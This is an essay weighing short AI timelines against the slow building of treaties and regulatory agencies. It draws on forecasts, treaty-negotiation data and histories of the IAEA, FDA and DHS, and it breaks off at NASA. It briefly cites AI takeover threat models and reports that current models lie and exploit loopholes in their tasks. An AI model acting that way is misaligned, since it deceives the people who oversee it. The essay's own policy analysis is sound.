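# Short AI Timelines and the Slowness of Institution-Building

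## The argument from short timelines and slow institutions

AI governance is the use of laws, regulatory agencies, treaties, technical standards and companies' internal rules to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Its institutions are largely modeled on those of older fields such as nuclear energy and aviation, which took years or decades to become effective. Many forecasters expect AI to develop faster than that, and think transformative AI, meaning AI able to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, may exist within a few years. Some fear that it will escape human control.

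If the forecasters are right and institutions remain as slow as before, a treaty or agency started today may not be working until after the decisive events. Some people conclude that safety efforts should focus instead on the few companies that build the most advanced systems, or on steps that a single state can take alone.

1. Transformative AI may come within a few years.
2. Treaties, agencies and regulatory expertise take longer than that to build.
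3. An institution that arrives late does little good.
4. Companies, or single states, can act sooner.
5. So effort should shift from building institutions to influencing companies or single states.

Premises 1, 2 and 4 are empirical. The first is a forecast, and such forecasts have changed a lot. Toby Ord notes in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that the average expected wait for human-level AI on the prediction site Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years. The record of past treaties and agencies is relevant to the second premise if AI resembles those cases. The fourth depends on how companies and governments behave in practice. Premise 3 is also empirical, but it depends partly on what counts as late. An agency that opens a year after the first transformative system can be useful if people still control that system and the company that owns it.

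The four premises do not support the recommendation in the conclusion without a further claim, that the faster actors would do enough good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a treaty has a 10% chance of taking effect in time and would then halve the risk of catastrophe, while a programme inside the companies would certainly be in time but would cut the risk by only 3%. The treaty is the better bet, because its expected cut is 5%. If the company programme would cut the risk by 10%, it would be the better bet, so people who agree on every date can still disagree about strategy.

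### Terms

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over when AI will reach a specified level of capability. A short timeline puts most of its probability within about five years. For example, someone who in December 2026 thinks there is a 70% chance of transformative AI before 2032 has a short timeline.

Lead time is the time from the decision to build an institution until it can do its job. If a legislature votes in 2027 for an AI testing agency, and the agency can first test an advanced model competently in 2031, the lead time is four years, even if it had a director and an office by 2028. Until then, the agency lacks capacity, meaning the staff, knowledge, tools and legal powers that the job requires. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, for example, controls exports of advanced chips, but Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, described it in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI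 and What I'm Doing Next* (2024) as severely short of staff and money.

The relevant deadline for premise 3 is the point of no return, after which an institution can no longer change the outcome. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, explains in *The date of AI Takeover* why it may come well before any AI holds power. In one of his examples, fairly weak AI systems spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition to slowing down becomes too strong, years before anyone builds a superhuman system. Kokotajlo adds that influence may decline gradually, with no single date to use as a deadline. The point of no return can also come after transformative AI, if people keep control of the first such systems.

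A lab-centred strategy tries to reduce risk by changing what the leading AI companies do, without waiting for law. A typical example is persuading a company to enlarge its alignment team, the researchers who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In a unilateral strategy, one company or state acts without the agreement of others, aiming to secure a good outcome for all. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a company that stops training more capable models, moves the staff from that work to alignment and products, and resumes if no competitor follows. A state would also be acting unilaterally if it hurried to build the most powerful AI first in order to set safe terms for everyone else.

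### The exchange of 2022

The fullest early statement of the argument was a reply to Brundage, who thought that timelines mattered much less. In July 2022 Brundage, then at OpenAI, posted *Why AGI timeline research/discourse might be overrated* (2022) on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that performs at human level across all cognitive tasks, though Brundage deliberately left the definition open. His central claim was that "the correct actions are mostly insensitive to timeline variations".

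Brundage accepted that extreme differences in timelines matter, such as one year against a hundred. Within a more reasonable range, he thought more rigorous risk assessment, better coordination among developers, competent people in companies and governments, a serious start on regulation, and basic safety research were all worth pursuing as fast as possible. Several of these help both now and later. For example, carefully assessing a current model reduces harm now and gives people practice for the next one. He and his colleagues had confidently expected large improvements in language and image generation between 2020 and 2022, but this foresight had not helped them prepare much, because the work required people to examine particular systems once they existed. He said realistic examples of policy conclusions that change with the timeline would sway him. When a commenter raised very expensive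 projects, he conceded that funding a preferred AI company might depend more on timelines than policy work did.

In December 2022, about three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Siméon Campos and Amber Dawn Ace published *AGI Timelines in Governance*, which is in effect a list of such examples. The ideas were Campos's, and Ace wrote them up. They compared a world in which AGI arrives before 2030 with one in which it arrives later. In the first, they gave an 85% chance that AGI would come from one of the fewer than fifteen companies already trying to build it, and a 60% chance that the supply of computing power would still be in few hands. In the second, they gave a 90% chance that more companies would be trying to build it, and an 80% chance that some governments would be too.

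Campos and Ace put a 70% probability on national policy having no strong positive effect before 2030. They expected policy to be slow because advocates first have to raise awareness, public opinion then has to shift, and politicians take note only when their constituents care. They thought the US government was indispensable for most of the policies that mattered, and they guessed that a large enough shift in public opinion would take more than seven years.

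In a footnote, they set the threshold for "strong" at measures comparable to forcing companies to isolate their most advanced models from outside networks during training. A law that only made companies publish their safety plans would fall well short of that, so the 70% is compatible with a fair amount of legislation. Campos also acknowledged, in reply to a commenter, that the European Union might do something ambitious, but doubted that the United States would copy it.

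The 75% they put on corporate governance is their confidence that such work is more promising if AGI comes before 2030 than if it comes after, though they expected to revise many of their figures. It is not the chance that the work succeeds, and it does not rank company work above work on national policy. Campos did prefer company work, and said in the comments that too many people were working on national policy and too few on companies. Their reasons for the 75% were that later there would be more companies to persuade and governments would also be in the race, and that some governance staff at the top companies already took the danger seriously. One commenter objected that a probability of being "more promising" is not very informative, and that it would be more useful to estimate how much more good the work does in one case than in the other, which seems right.

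They also put 75% probability on the view that the best strategies on short timelines have a wider spread between good and bad results. There is less time to explore options, and slow, safe strategies may not mature. Their example was a funder who wants a certain organisation to exist and has found good but not ideal founders. The funder should probably wait a couple of years for better founders if AGI is twenty years off, but fund these ones now if it is seven years off. A commenter answered that such risky bets look attractive mainly to people who are overconfident about when AGI will arrive.

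Parts of the post are dated. Campos and Ace named OpenAI and DeepMind as the most likely builders of AGI and did not list Anthropic. They leaned towards not publicising the danger to the general public (60%), for fear of drawing governments into the race, and they limited that advice to a period, now over, in which governments knew little about AGI. Their warning about large coordination efforts (80%) has held up better, partly because they qualified it by saying that anyone whose plan depended on such an effort should start building the coalition within a few years.

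The two sides disagreed less than it appears. Brundage was listing actions that are good on any plausible timeline. Campos and Ace were ranking actions, which they said was necessary because talent is limited and people who do one thing cannot do another. Both can be right, in which case the dispute is about how scarce people and money are. A more fundamental objection, also from a commenter, is that companies seldom take costly precautions at the request of activists, and usually take them when a powerful state makes them a condition of doing business. If so, the lab-centred route depends partly on government, and premise 4 is somewhat weaker.

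Brundage later changed his position, though not to that of Campos and Ace. In October 2024, when Fortune (2024) reported his departure from OpenAI, he wrote that he had changed his mind about the value of forecasting, because most policymakers will not act until a situation looks urgent. He also accepted a version of premise 2. He thought dozens of companies would have systems capable of catastrophic harm within a few years, which left little time to set up new institutions. He concluded that governments should use their existing legal powers and that people should work on implementing laws already passed, such as the EU's AI Act. Two months later, in *Time's Up for AI Policy* (2024), he called AI that surpasses people in nearly every cognitive domain almost certain within a few years, and asked for comprehensive American regulation by the end of 2025, which did not happen.

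### Short timelines as a case for government action

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts the first two premises about as fully as anyone. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) he complains of a "mismatch in timescale", because in the several years Congress can take to act, AI can go from a toy to what he calls a country of geniuses in a datacenter. Yet he asks for binding regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models and government power to block their release. He wants the state to be able to overrule his own company, which is one of those a lab-centred strategy would rely on. His account also suggests why governments start late. He argues that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might well have missed them.

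The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, goes much further. It spent most of its history on technical alignment research and turned towards policy and public communication from mid-2023 (*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, 2025). Its staff think superintelligence may come soon, and they want governments to stop it by treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It proposes a halt led by the United States and China, which might last for decades. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a level some 2025 models already exceeded, and supervise runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also confine large groups of AI chips to monitored sites and restrict research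 that leads towards superintelligence.

This position differs from the lab-centred one because of the further claim under step 5. Scher and colleagues hold that the companies are not on track to solve alignment before they build superintelligence. As evidence, they point to easier problems that remain unsolved: users can still trick models into producing what developers try to block, and models still lie and exploit loopholes in their tasks. A cautious company cannot fix this by stopping, because its rivals would carry on. They estimate that even if the whole United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. If moving faster only brings failure sooner, a treaty is still the better option, even if it is unlikely to succeed.

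Short timelines are then a reason to negotiate quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in four years inspectors would have to watch for groups of chips 81 times smaller than they would today. An ordinary safety agency must be ready before transformative AI arrives, whereas a halt that works postpones its arrival. But the halt must still take effect before anyone trains a system that is dangerous merely to run, or one that can largely automate AI research.

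The strength of this case depends on its pessimism about the companies, which Scher and colleagues say they do not fully defend. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. That gives readers who doubt the pessimism a reason to support a halt, but it does not make a treaty more likely, and they concede that the political will for one does not exist. They therefore propose starting with smaller steps, such as transparency measures, and having a full treaty text ready.

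Others with similar fears have drawn similar conclusions. Kokotajlo and his co-authors recommend a policy path for delaying superintelligence, which he discussed on a Lawfare podcast. Andrea Miotti, whom Campos thanked in 2022 for comments on the post, argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should act now rather than wait for another warning shot (an event short of catastrophe that makes a larger danger plain).

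Miotti does not want to wait for a crisis, but others reply to premise 2 that crises have sometimes cut institutions' response times from years to weeks. If AI produces such a crisis before the point of no return, lead times from calmer periods will be a poor guide to how fast governments can move.

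## How long treaties have taken: the statistical record

Published figures on how long treaties take usually cover only one or two of the several stages a treaty passes through. First, someone has to persuade governments to take up the subject. Negotiators then work out a text, and governments sign it. A state usually isn't bound by the terms until it also ratifies the treaty, which often requires a vote in its legislature. The treaty enters into force once enough states have ratified it. If the treaty limits something that states could hide, such as warheads or large AI training runs, an organisation must then recruit and equip inspectors and gain access to the places they need to see.

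A treaty's lead time runs to the end of that last stage, but most of the statistics cover only the negotiation, so a reported average of three years usually leaves out the later stages.

### A forecast for the United States and China

The most direct attempt to apply such statistics to AI is Oliver Guest's 2023 study for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. Guest imagined an agreement to stop companies and governments, above all in the United States and China, from training models likely to be both powerful and misaligned. On-chip mechanisms and on-site inspections would show whether members complied. The agreement did not have to be a formal treaty, and Guest thought it at least 40% likely that it would start as something looser.

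To estimate how long the talks would take, he chose five reference classes (sets of similar past cases), found the mean time for each, and gave each a weight.

| Reference class | Weight | Mean time | What the clock measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow | 10% | 3.4 years | Start of formal talks to signature |
| First agreements on key categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 years | Start of formal talks to signature |
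| Nuclear safeguards agreements of richer states | 20% | 9.4 years | Joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty to entry into force of the safeguards agreement |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 years | First written proposal to signature |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 years | First written proposal to signature |

The weighted mean is 0.1 × 3.4 + 0.2 × 3.9 + 0.2 × 9.4 + 0.2 × 2.9 + 0.3 × 3.2, or about 4.5 years. The safeguards class contributes 1.9 of those years. In a safeguards agreement, a state without nuclear weapons lets the International Atomic Energy Agency check that it is keeping its promise not to build any. Dropping the safeguards class and scaling up the other weights to sum to 1 lowers the mean to about 3.3 years.

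One could argue for dropping this class, because its durations include time before talks began and after signature, and because a state that had already joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty may have felt little hurry about the follow-up. But it is also the only one of the five classes made up of inspection arrangements, which Guest's agreement would depend on, so it is probably worth keeping for anyone who expects inspection to be the hard part.

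The other four averages are close together, but they are not fully independent because the classes overlap, as Guest acknowledged. The last class is a subset of the one before it. SALT I, the first US–Soviet agreement to limit strategic weapons, is in both of the first two classes, and the second class contains only three treaties. In Guest's combined distribution, 90% of the probability fell between 2.1 and 9.4 years, but he warned that the true spread was wider.

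He then adjusted for ways in which AI might differ from the historical cases. He made the largest adjustment for fear, because leaders who dread a catastrophe should negotiate faster than leaders did in the past. He reduced it somewhat because even frightened leaders may stall while they learn which safety measures work. He also expected faster negotiations because of better technology, such as language models that search for compromises both sides would accept, and because of groundwork that people could lay beforehand. The adjustment for technology was medium-sized and the one for groundwork was small.

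Guest also made two small adjustments in the other direction. One was because compliance is somewhat harder to verify for AI than for many of the weapons in his classes, although a limit on computing power is easier to check than a rule about software. The other was because states seem to have made fewer international agreements since the Cold War ended. Finally, he started the count earlier, at a surge of concern, when policymakers and the public worry enough about extreme risks for drastic measures to become possible. He expected this to add only months.

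Guest forecast about four years from the surge to a signature, with a 90% interval of two to eight, so his adjustments moved the estimate only about half a year from the historical average. Someone who thinks fear speeds up governments much more than Guest thought could accept all his data and still reach a far shorter estimate.

The four years apply only if the two governments hold serious negotiations, which Guest defined as talks that would eventually succeed unless a catastrophe or the point of no return came first. He put the chance of such talks at 40%, given a surge of concern in both countries and a strong campaign by people working on AI governance. He got this by multiplying a 60% chance that the United States and some allies would informally agree on what they wanted by a 70% chance that serious talks with China would follow. Both numbers came from introspection. Guest had looked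 hard for data on how often proposed agreements come about but found no good dataset.

Guest had in mind a roughly lognormal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of late dates. If its median is four years, serious talks have about a 25% chance of producing a signature within three years of the surge, and about a 70% chance within five. Multiplying by the 40% chance that serious talks happen at all gives an overall chance of a signature of about 10% within three years and 28% within five.

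Guest expected little delay after signature. He gave a 70% chance that, within six months, the terms would be fully in force or states would mostly be following them informally. He reasoned that governments frightened enough to sign would begin to comply at once, perhaps even during the talks. He had thought about this less than the rest, and said that two more months of work might move his estimate to anywhere between 40% and 80%.

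The forecast is weakest on verification. Guest assumed that negotiators would settle the details during the talks, and he had not looked at how long past verification systems took to establish. He conceded that the delay could be substantial if states did not trust each other enough to comply without rigorous checks and the checks were complex. He describes the United States and China as adversaries, so those conditions could easily be the normal case.

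### The data behind the averages

The last two rows of the table, which make up half of Guest's weighting, rely on one dataset. Gilligan and Simonelli introduced it in *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations* (2006) because scholars had almost no systematic evidence on how states negotiate multilateral agreements. It covers 170 agreements in several fields and records how long the talks lasted, how many states took part and who made the first proposal.

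Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, analysed 168 agreements and found that when an intergovernmental organisation, such as the United Nations, made the first proposal, security talks lasted longer but talks in other fields were shorter. Perhaps such organisations take up security problems that the great powers have been avoiding, in which case the difficulty of the problem explains the delay. If the proposer itself makes the difference, an AI agreement that governments regard as a security matter would go faster if the United States or China proposed it than if an intergovernmental organisation did.

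Trade agreements provide larger samples of similar deals. In *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, Moser and Rose examined 88 regional trade agreements and found that talks took an average of 28 months from their announced start to a deal, which was often signed weeks or months later. They also found that rounds of worldwide trade talks grew longer as more countries took part.

Putting an agreement into effect can take longer than negotiating it. The World Economic Forum (2016) reported figures from the Peterson Institute for International Economics on 20 US bilateral trade agreements. On average, they took a year and a half to negotiate but more than three and a half years to reach implementation, so over half the time came after negotiations had ended. The agreement between the United States and Jordan took only four months to negotiate but a year and a half to implement.

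An agreement's intended duration also seems to affect how long it takes to negotiate. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) reports that, in a random sample from several fields, agreements without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as agreements with end dates and other short-term agreements. The proposed explanation is that states bargain harder over terms that will bind them for longer. The halt that Scher and colleagues want might last for decades, which would put it among the slower agreements to negotiate. Negotiators could save time by agreeing to a halt of a few years and then renewing it, at the risk that a party later declines to renew. But this may save less time than the sample suggests, because states may put end dates on agreements that were already easier to negotiate.

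Barbara Koremenos's book *The Continent of International Law* helps show how typical an AI agreement would be. Koremenos drew a random sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security from the United Nations' register of treaties, and recorded what they contain rather than how long they took. Just over half provide for any monitoring, and some of those rely only on self-reporting by members. Disarmament agreements are more demanding, with 63% giving an intergovernmental organisation a formal part in monitoring, compared with less than a quarter of other security agreements. The average agreement does not create an intergovernmental body.

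Guest's agreement would need inspections, technical monitoring and dedicated institutions. The average multilateral agreement requires much less, so the 2.9-year average is probably too low an estimate for an AI agreement, even allowing for urgency.

### From signature to entry into force

Knowledge Ecology International's *Number of Countries to Enter into Force* lists how long treaties took to gain legal effect after they were agreed. The median was about three and a half years for 29 treaties on intellectual property, and a little under two years for 21 others on subjects from outer space to tobacco.

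These delays depend partly on how many states must ratify. The Outer Space Treaty required five ratifications and was in force within ten months. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out the rules for treaties, required 35 and took almost eleven years. But the threshold does not determine the delay by itself. The Convention on the Rights of the Child required 20 ratifications and received them in about nine months.

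An agreement between two states needs only two ratifications, which removes one source of delay. But in the United States, a formal treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. An executive agreement, which Guest also considered, avoids that vote, but a later president can abandon it more easily.

### The mine ban and the law of the sea

Treaty times vary widely around the averages. In October 1996, Canada hosted a conference in Ottawa on banning anti-personnel mines. That December, the UN General Assembly voted 155 to none, with ten abstentions, for pursuing a binding ban. According to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's own history, Austria called a meeting of experts on the text two months later, and a two-day meeting on verification followed in April 1997. Delegates adopted the final text in Oslo in September 1997, and 122 countries signed. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Ottawa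 Treaty* recounts that the process ended in Ottawa, 14 months after it began there, and that the treaty entered into force on 1 March 1999. The treaty therefore took 29 months to go from the first conference to legal force.

The process was fast partly because the organisers did not wait for reluctant powers. A core group including Canada, Norway, South Africa and Mexico led the work, and the United States, Russia and China stayed out. A ban on mines can still do a great deal of good without them, because many of the countries where mines were injuring people joined. But an agreement on AI training runs that left out the United States and China would miss most of the runs it was meant to control.

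By contrast, more than 150 countries negotiated the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which covers the use of all the world's oceans. *The Tribunal*, a history from the convention's own court, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), traces the convention's origins to November 1967, when Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador, called for an international regime for the seabed. Negotiations opened in 1973 and lasted nine years. The convention entered into force 12 years later, in November 1994. Earlier that year, states had adopted a further agreement on how to carry out Part XI, the section on the deep seabed, and that agreement entered into force in 1996.

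The negotiating time depends on where the count starts and ends. The International Seabed Authority's *The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea at 40* refers to more than 14 years of negotiations, which includes preparatory work before the conference. Counting from Pardo's speech to entry into force gives 27 years. Most datasets would record one of the shorter figures for this treaty. Guest acknowledged a similar limitation in his own historical figures, which leave out progress made before formal talks began.

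### Negotiations that end without a treaty

A dataset of signed treaties also leaves out every attempt that failed. When Moser and Rose wrote about the Doha round of world trade talks, it had lasted more than a decade with no end in sight. An average over concluded agreements would not include it.

In *Choosing not to conclude*, Konken (2021) traced 68 attempts by the United States and Canada to negotiate preferential trade agreements between 1980 and 2020, using press releases, archived government websites and leaked cables. She classed an attempt as failed if the parties had not met for 18 months and had no stated plan to meet in the next 12. By this measure, 31 attempts (46%) had failed. The failed talks lasted 36.6 months on average, while the others, two of which were still in progress, averaged 21.8 months.

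Counting only the successes leaves out nearly half the attempts, and the omitted ones lasted longer on average. A government about to open talks might wait 22 months for an agreement if the talks succeed, but there is a large chance that it will never get one.

Nearly all the failures came during negotiation rather than at ratification. Konken suggests that leaders abandon a deal early when they can see that their legislature would reject it. Failed talks also involved more parties, about ten on average compared with three for successful talks. Changes of leader mattered too. US President George W. Bush and Canadian Prime Minister Stephen Harper both launched many negotiations that were unfinished when they left office, and their successors did not always share their priorities. Canada and four Central American countries negotiated for 113 months before Canada gave up and pursued a deal with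 Honduras alone. Any negotiation between the United States and China that lasts four years will overlap with a US presidential election.

The 46% figure is only a rough guide to AI. Konken attributes the failures, which are concentrated after the mid-2000s, partly to governments having less to lose without a deal, because tariffs were already low and many agreements were already in place. Governments that feared a catastrophe would be less willing to walk away. But Konken also found that the political distance between the two partners mattered most for success, and the United States and China are far apart. Trade negotiators can also copy much of their text from earlier agreements, as Konken notes, whereas the first treaty to limit AI training would have no close precedent.

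### Whether treaties achieve their aims

Even a treaty that is in force may change little. In 2022 Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published the first systematic review of quantitative research on the effects of treaties, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Poirier told Nautilus (*Do International Treaties Work?*) that they searched about 24,000 records. They reviewed 224 studies and pooled the results of the 82 better ones. The studies they analysed dealt with 53 treaties.

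Only treaties on trade and finance consistently produced their intended effects. In the other five fields, including security and the environment, the pooled studies showed no measurable benefit. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, add that some treaties may have done harm. The Convention on the Rights of the Child, which had entered into force quickly, had the worst results. Studies associated it with worse human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing that they will face few consequences for breaking them.

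Outside trade and finance, the only design choice that seemed to help was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty's governing body. Provisions for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. This is evidence against any AI agreement under which members would report to one another and face no penalty. It is weaker evidence against an agreement with intrusive inspections, because counting chips in a data centre is very different from reading governments' reports on human rights, even though both are forms of oversight.

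The review has two further limits. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many treaties may appear ineffective because nobody has studied them rigorously enough. They also included only treaties among more than two countries, which excluded the agreements between Washington and Moscow in Guest's first class, even though those are closer to what Guest proposed than most of the treaties in the review. Larger negotiations appeared to produce weaker treaties, perhaps because negotiators dilute the terms until everyone can accept them, and an agreement between two powers would have an advantage in that respect.

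Poirier and Hoffman also report that studies found larger effects when they measured them at signature than at ratification or entry into force. They infer that the negotiation and the expectations it creates may have more effect than the legal process that follows. If so, the years between signature and legal force matter less than they seem to, and Guest's expectation of early informal compliance becomes more plausible. But governments may sign when they have already decided to change course, in which case the signature would coincide with the improvement without causing it. Informal compliance is also of limited use between rivals who suspect each other of training in secret, because neither can rely on it until inspectors are at work.

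## How long agencies have taken to become competent: case histories

A new agency has to go through several steps before it can do its job. Once a statute exists, the agency needs a budget. It then recruits staff, writes rules and technical standards, and develops inspection methods. Eventually it accuses someone of breaking the rules and learns whether courts or governments will back it. It also needs some trust from the people it regulates, who know far more about their own plants and products than any inspector and can make the work easy or hard.

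Urgency speeds up the statute and the budget most, because both depend on votes. Money helps with hiring if qualified people exist and will accept the pay. The US federal government takes about 100 days on average to fill a post, so recruitment alone need not take years. Officials can write rules quickly if they can copy them from an older field, but not if nobody yet knows what a safe product looks like. The remaining steps depend more on experience, because inspectors must try a method at real sites to learn what it misses, and trust comes from repeated dealings.

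### The International Atomic Energy Agency

People who want an international regulator for AI often propose modeling it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency is best known for its safeguards, but the idea of safeguards is older than the agency. *Nuclear Safeguards* (Fischer, 2007) recounts that in November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada offered to share nuclear science once enforceable safeguards existed. The following year the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put the most dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. The Soviet Union made a counter-proposal, and both plans failed as the Cold War set in.

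Seven years later, President Eisenhower proposed a more modest agency. Most of the dates below come from its official history, David Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*. Fischer was a South African diplomat who helped negotiate the agency's statute and then worked there for more than two decades.

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Eisenhower proposes the agency | December 1953 |
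| 81 states approve the statute | October 1956 |
| The statute enters into force | July 1957 |
| The safeguards division gets its first member | July 1958 |
| First rules, for small reactors only | January 1961 |
| First inspection, at a research reactor in Norway | 1962 |
| Rules for large reactors, reprocessing plants and fuel factories | 1964 to 1968 |
| First training course for inspectors | 1969 |
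| Rules for all the civilian nuclear material in a country | 1971 |
| First finding that a state had broken its agreement | July 1991 |
| Wider powers to look for undeclared activity | May 1997 |

The first inspection came about six years after states approved the statute, and much of that delay was political. In June 1958 India, with Soviet support, proposed doing without a safeguards division for the time being, and lost the vote 17 to 6. Many governments were shocked at the idea of admitting foreign inspectors to their most advanced laboratories. The first rules for inspections therefore gave a state at least a week's notice of each routine visit and let the state choose the inspectors' route.

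The slow start also helped keep the agency's safeguards out of most of Western Europe until 1978. In 1958 the United States agreed to let EURATOM, the nuclear body of what became the European Union, do its own checking there. Washington mainly wanted to strengthen European unity, but it also agreed because EURATOM already had working safeguards and the IAEA had none.

In June 1963 the Soviet Union unexpectedly came out in favour of safeguards, which Fischer attributes mainly to its fear of West Germany's nuclear programme. The rules for small reactors had taken two and a half years of quarrelling after the first safeguards official was appointed. After the Soviet shift, a working group replaced them with a fuller and much clearer system in about a year. In 1970 the Non-Proliferation Treaty made the agency responsible for checking all civilian nuclear material in member states without nuclear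 weapons. A committee of 48 governments wrote the rules for this in under nine months, helped somewhat by two years of expert work on methods of accounting for nuclear material and by a practice negotiation the agency had held with Finland.

Countries were slow to trust the IAEA's inspectors. When the United States wanted them to replace American inspectors in the countries it supplied with nuclear fuel, nearly all of those countries objected. They knew the American inspectors, and the new ones might come from hostile states. They gave way largely because they still needed American fuel.

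By 1991 the agency was good at its assigned task of auditing what states declared. Iraq had apparently been running a secret weapons programme since 1981. Inspectors checked the reactors at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad twice a year. Some of the more than 80 other buildings on the site housed weapons work, but inspectors had no right to enter them on routine visits. In April 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered a search, and Iraq had to give inspectors unrestricted access. The first team began work six weeks later. By the end of October, inspectors had uncovered three methods of enriching uranium and a programme to design a bomb.

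They succeeded so quickly because they could go anywhere and because the United States told them where to look. They also had three decades of experience, which a new agency would lack.

Giving inspectors wider powers in other countries took longer. The IAEA began a reform programme in 1993 that it hoped to finish in two years, but the resulting Additional Protocol needed 55 committee meetings and won approval only in May 1997. The protocol is voluntary, and Davenport (2022) notes in *The Evolution of a Nonproliferation Icon* that several states have refused to negotiate one. By June 2025 the IAEA had additional protocols in force with 144 of the 191 states that had safeguards agreements. Guinea and Somalia followed in 2026, according to the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

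How long the IAEA took to become competent depends on the job. After its statute was approved, the agency took about six years to inspect a small declared reactor, fifteen to have rules for auditing a whole country, and forty to gain broad powers to search for what a country had hidden. The time an AI agency needs would probably also depend on the job, because counting the chips in data centres that companies have declared is much easier than finding a data centre that a government wants to conceal.

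### The Food and Drug Administration

In the United States, the power to regulate medicines grew in three stages. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 banned adulterated and mislabelled products. The Bureau of Chemistry, the part of the Agriculture Department that became the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had already studied adulterated food for more than twenty years. But it could act only after a product was on sale. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the ban on false labels did not cover false claims to cure disease. Congress banned such claims the next year, but prosecutors had to prove that the seller intended to defraud.

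A bill to replace the 1906 law had been stalled in Congress since 1933. In the autumn of 1937, Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent, killed more than 100 people, and the new law passed the following June. It required manufacturers to show the FDA that a drug was safe before selling it, but they could go ahead if the agency did not object within a set period.

The third stage followed thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, most of them outside the United States. The 1962 amendments required manufacturers to prove that a drug worked and the FDA to approve it before sale. The proof requirement also covered drugs that had reached the market since 1938. The FDA did not have enough experts to judge thousands of old products, so in 1966 it turned to the National Academy of Sciences for help. In 1970 it issued detailed rules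 on what counted as an adequate and well-controlled study. Companies fought some of the resulting decisions in court, and the agency was still working through the old drugs in the 1980s.

Public alarm produced each of the later laws within about a year of the disaster behind it. But it couldn't supply the expertise needed to apply the 1962 law, or settle in advance what would count as good evidence. AI regulators are in a similar position, because researchers still disagree about which tests would show that a model is safe.

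The thalidomide case also shows that an agency can be useful long before it is mature. From 1960 Frances Kelsey, a new reviewer at the FDA working under the weaker law of 1938, kept asking the American distributor for more evidence of safety and never let the drug onto the market. If the FDA had waited for the powers it gained in 1962, many more American children would have been born with thalidomide injuries.

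### The response to September 11

Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) in November 2001, ten weeks after the September 11 attacks, and gave it a year to put federal screeners in place at more than 400 airports. The TSA met the deadline by hiring over 50,000 people. That was close to a record for staffing a new agency, but an agency's lead time does not end when its staff are in place.

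In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock weapons or explosives past TSA screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Such tests are meant to be hard, and the investigators knew the system's weak points, so the figure does not show that screening deters nobody. But it was a poor result for an agency that had been running for more than 13 years with plenty of money and public support.

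The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which absorbed the TSA, opened in 2003. Congress had created it by merging 22 agencies, some of which already had serious management problems. That year the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, put the merger on its list of high-risk programmes. GAO had found in earlier research on mergers that even successful transformations of large organisations can take at least five to seven years (summarised in GAO 2007).

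DHS has taken much longer. In 2013, after ten years, GAO narrowed its concern from the merger as a whole to the department's management. Of the 31 management improvements GAO wanted, the department had fully or mostly made eight, partly made 16 and only begun seven (Government Executive, 2013). GAO's *DHS Management* reports that in November 2015 the department's auditor found serious weaknesses in the security of its financial computer systems for the twelfth year running. By 2021 the department met three of the five conditions for leaving the list, according to GAO's *Department of Homeland Security* (2021). Its computer and financial systems were still on the list in March 2025, when Currie told Congress in *Department of Homeland Security* (2025) that 459 of GAO's recommendations remained open.

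This record is mostly about administration. Border officers and the Coast Guard kept working throughout because they already knew their jobs, and a department can protect a border reasonably well even if its accounting software is bad. A new AI agency would also be far smaller than DHS and would not have to be formed from 22 existing agencies. DHS is therefore weak evidence that an AI regulator would need twenty years, but better evidence against reorganising existing bodies during an emergency, when a merger takes staff time away from the emergency itself.

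### NASA

NASA is the best counterexample to the claim that governments cannot build a technically excellent organisation quickly. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957, and NASA opened on 1 October 1958. It put John Glenn into orbit less than three and a half years after opening.

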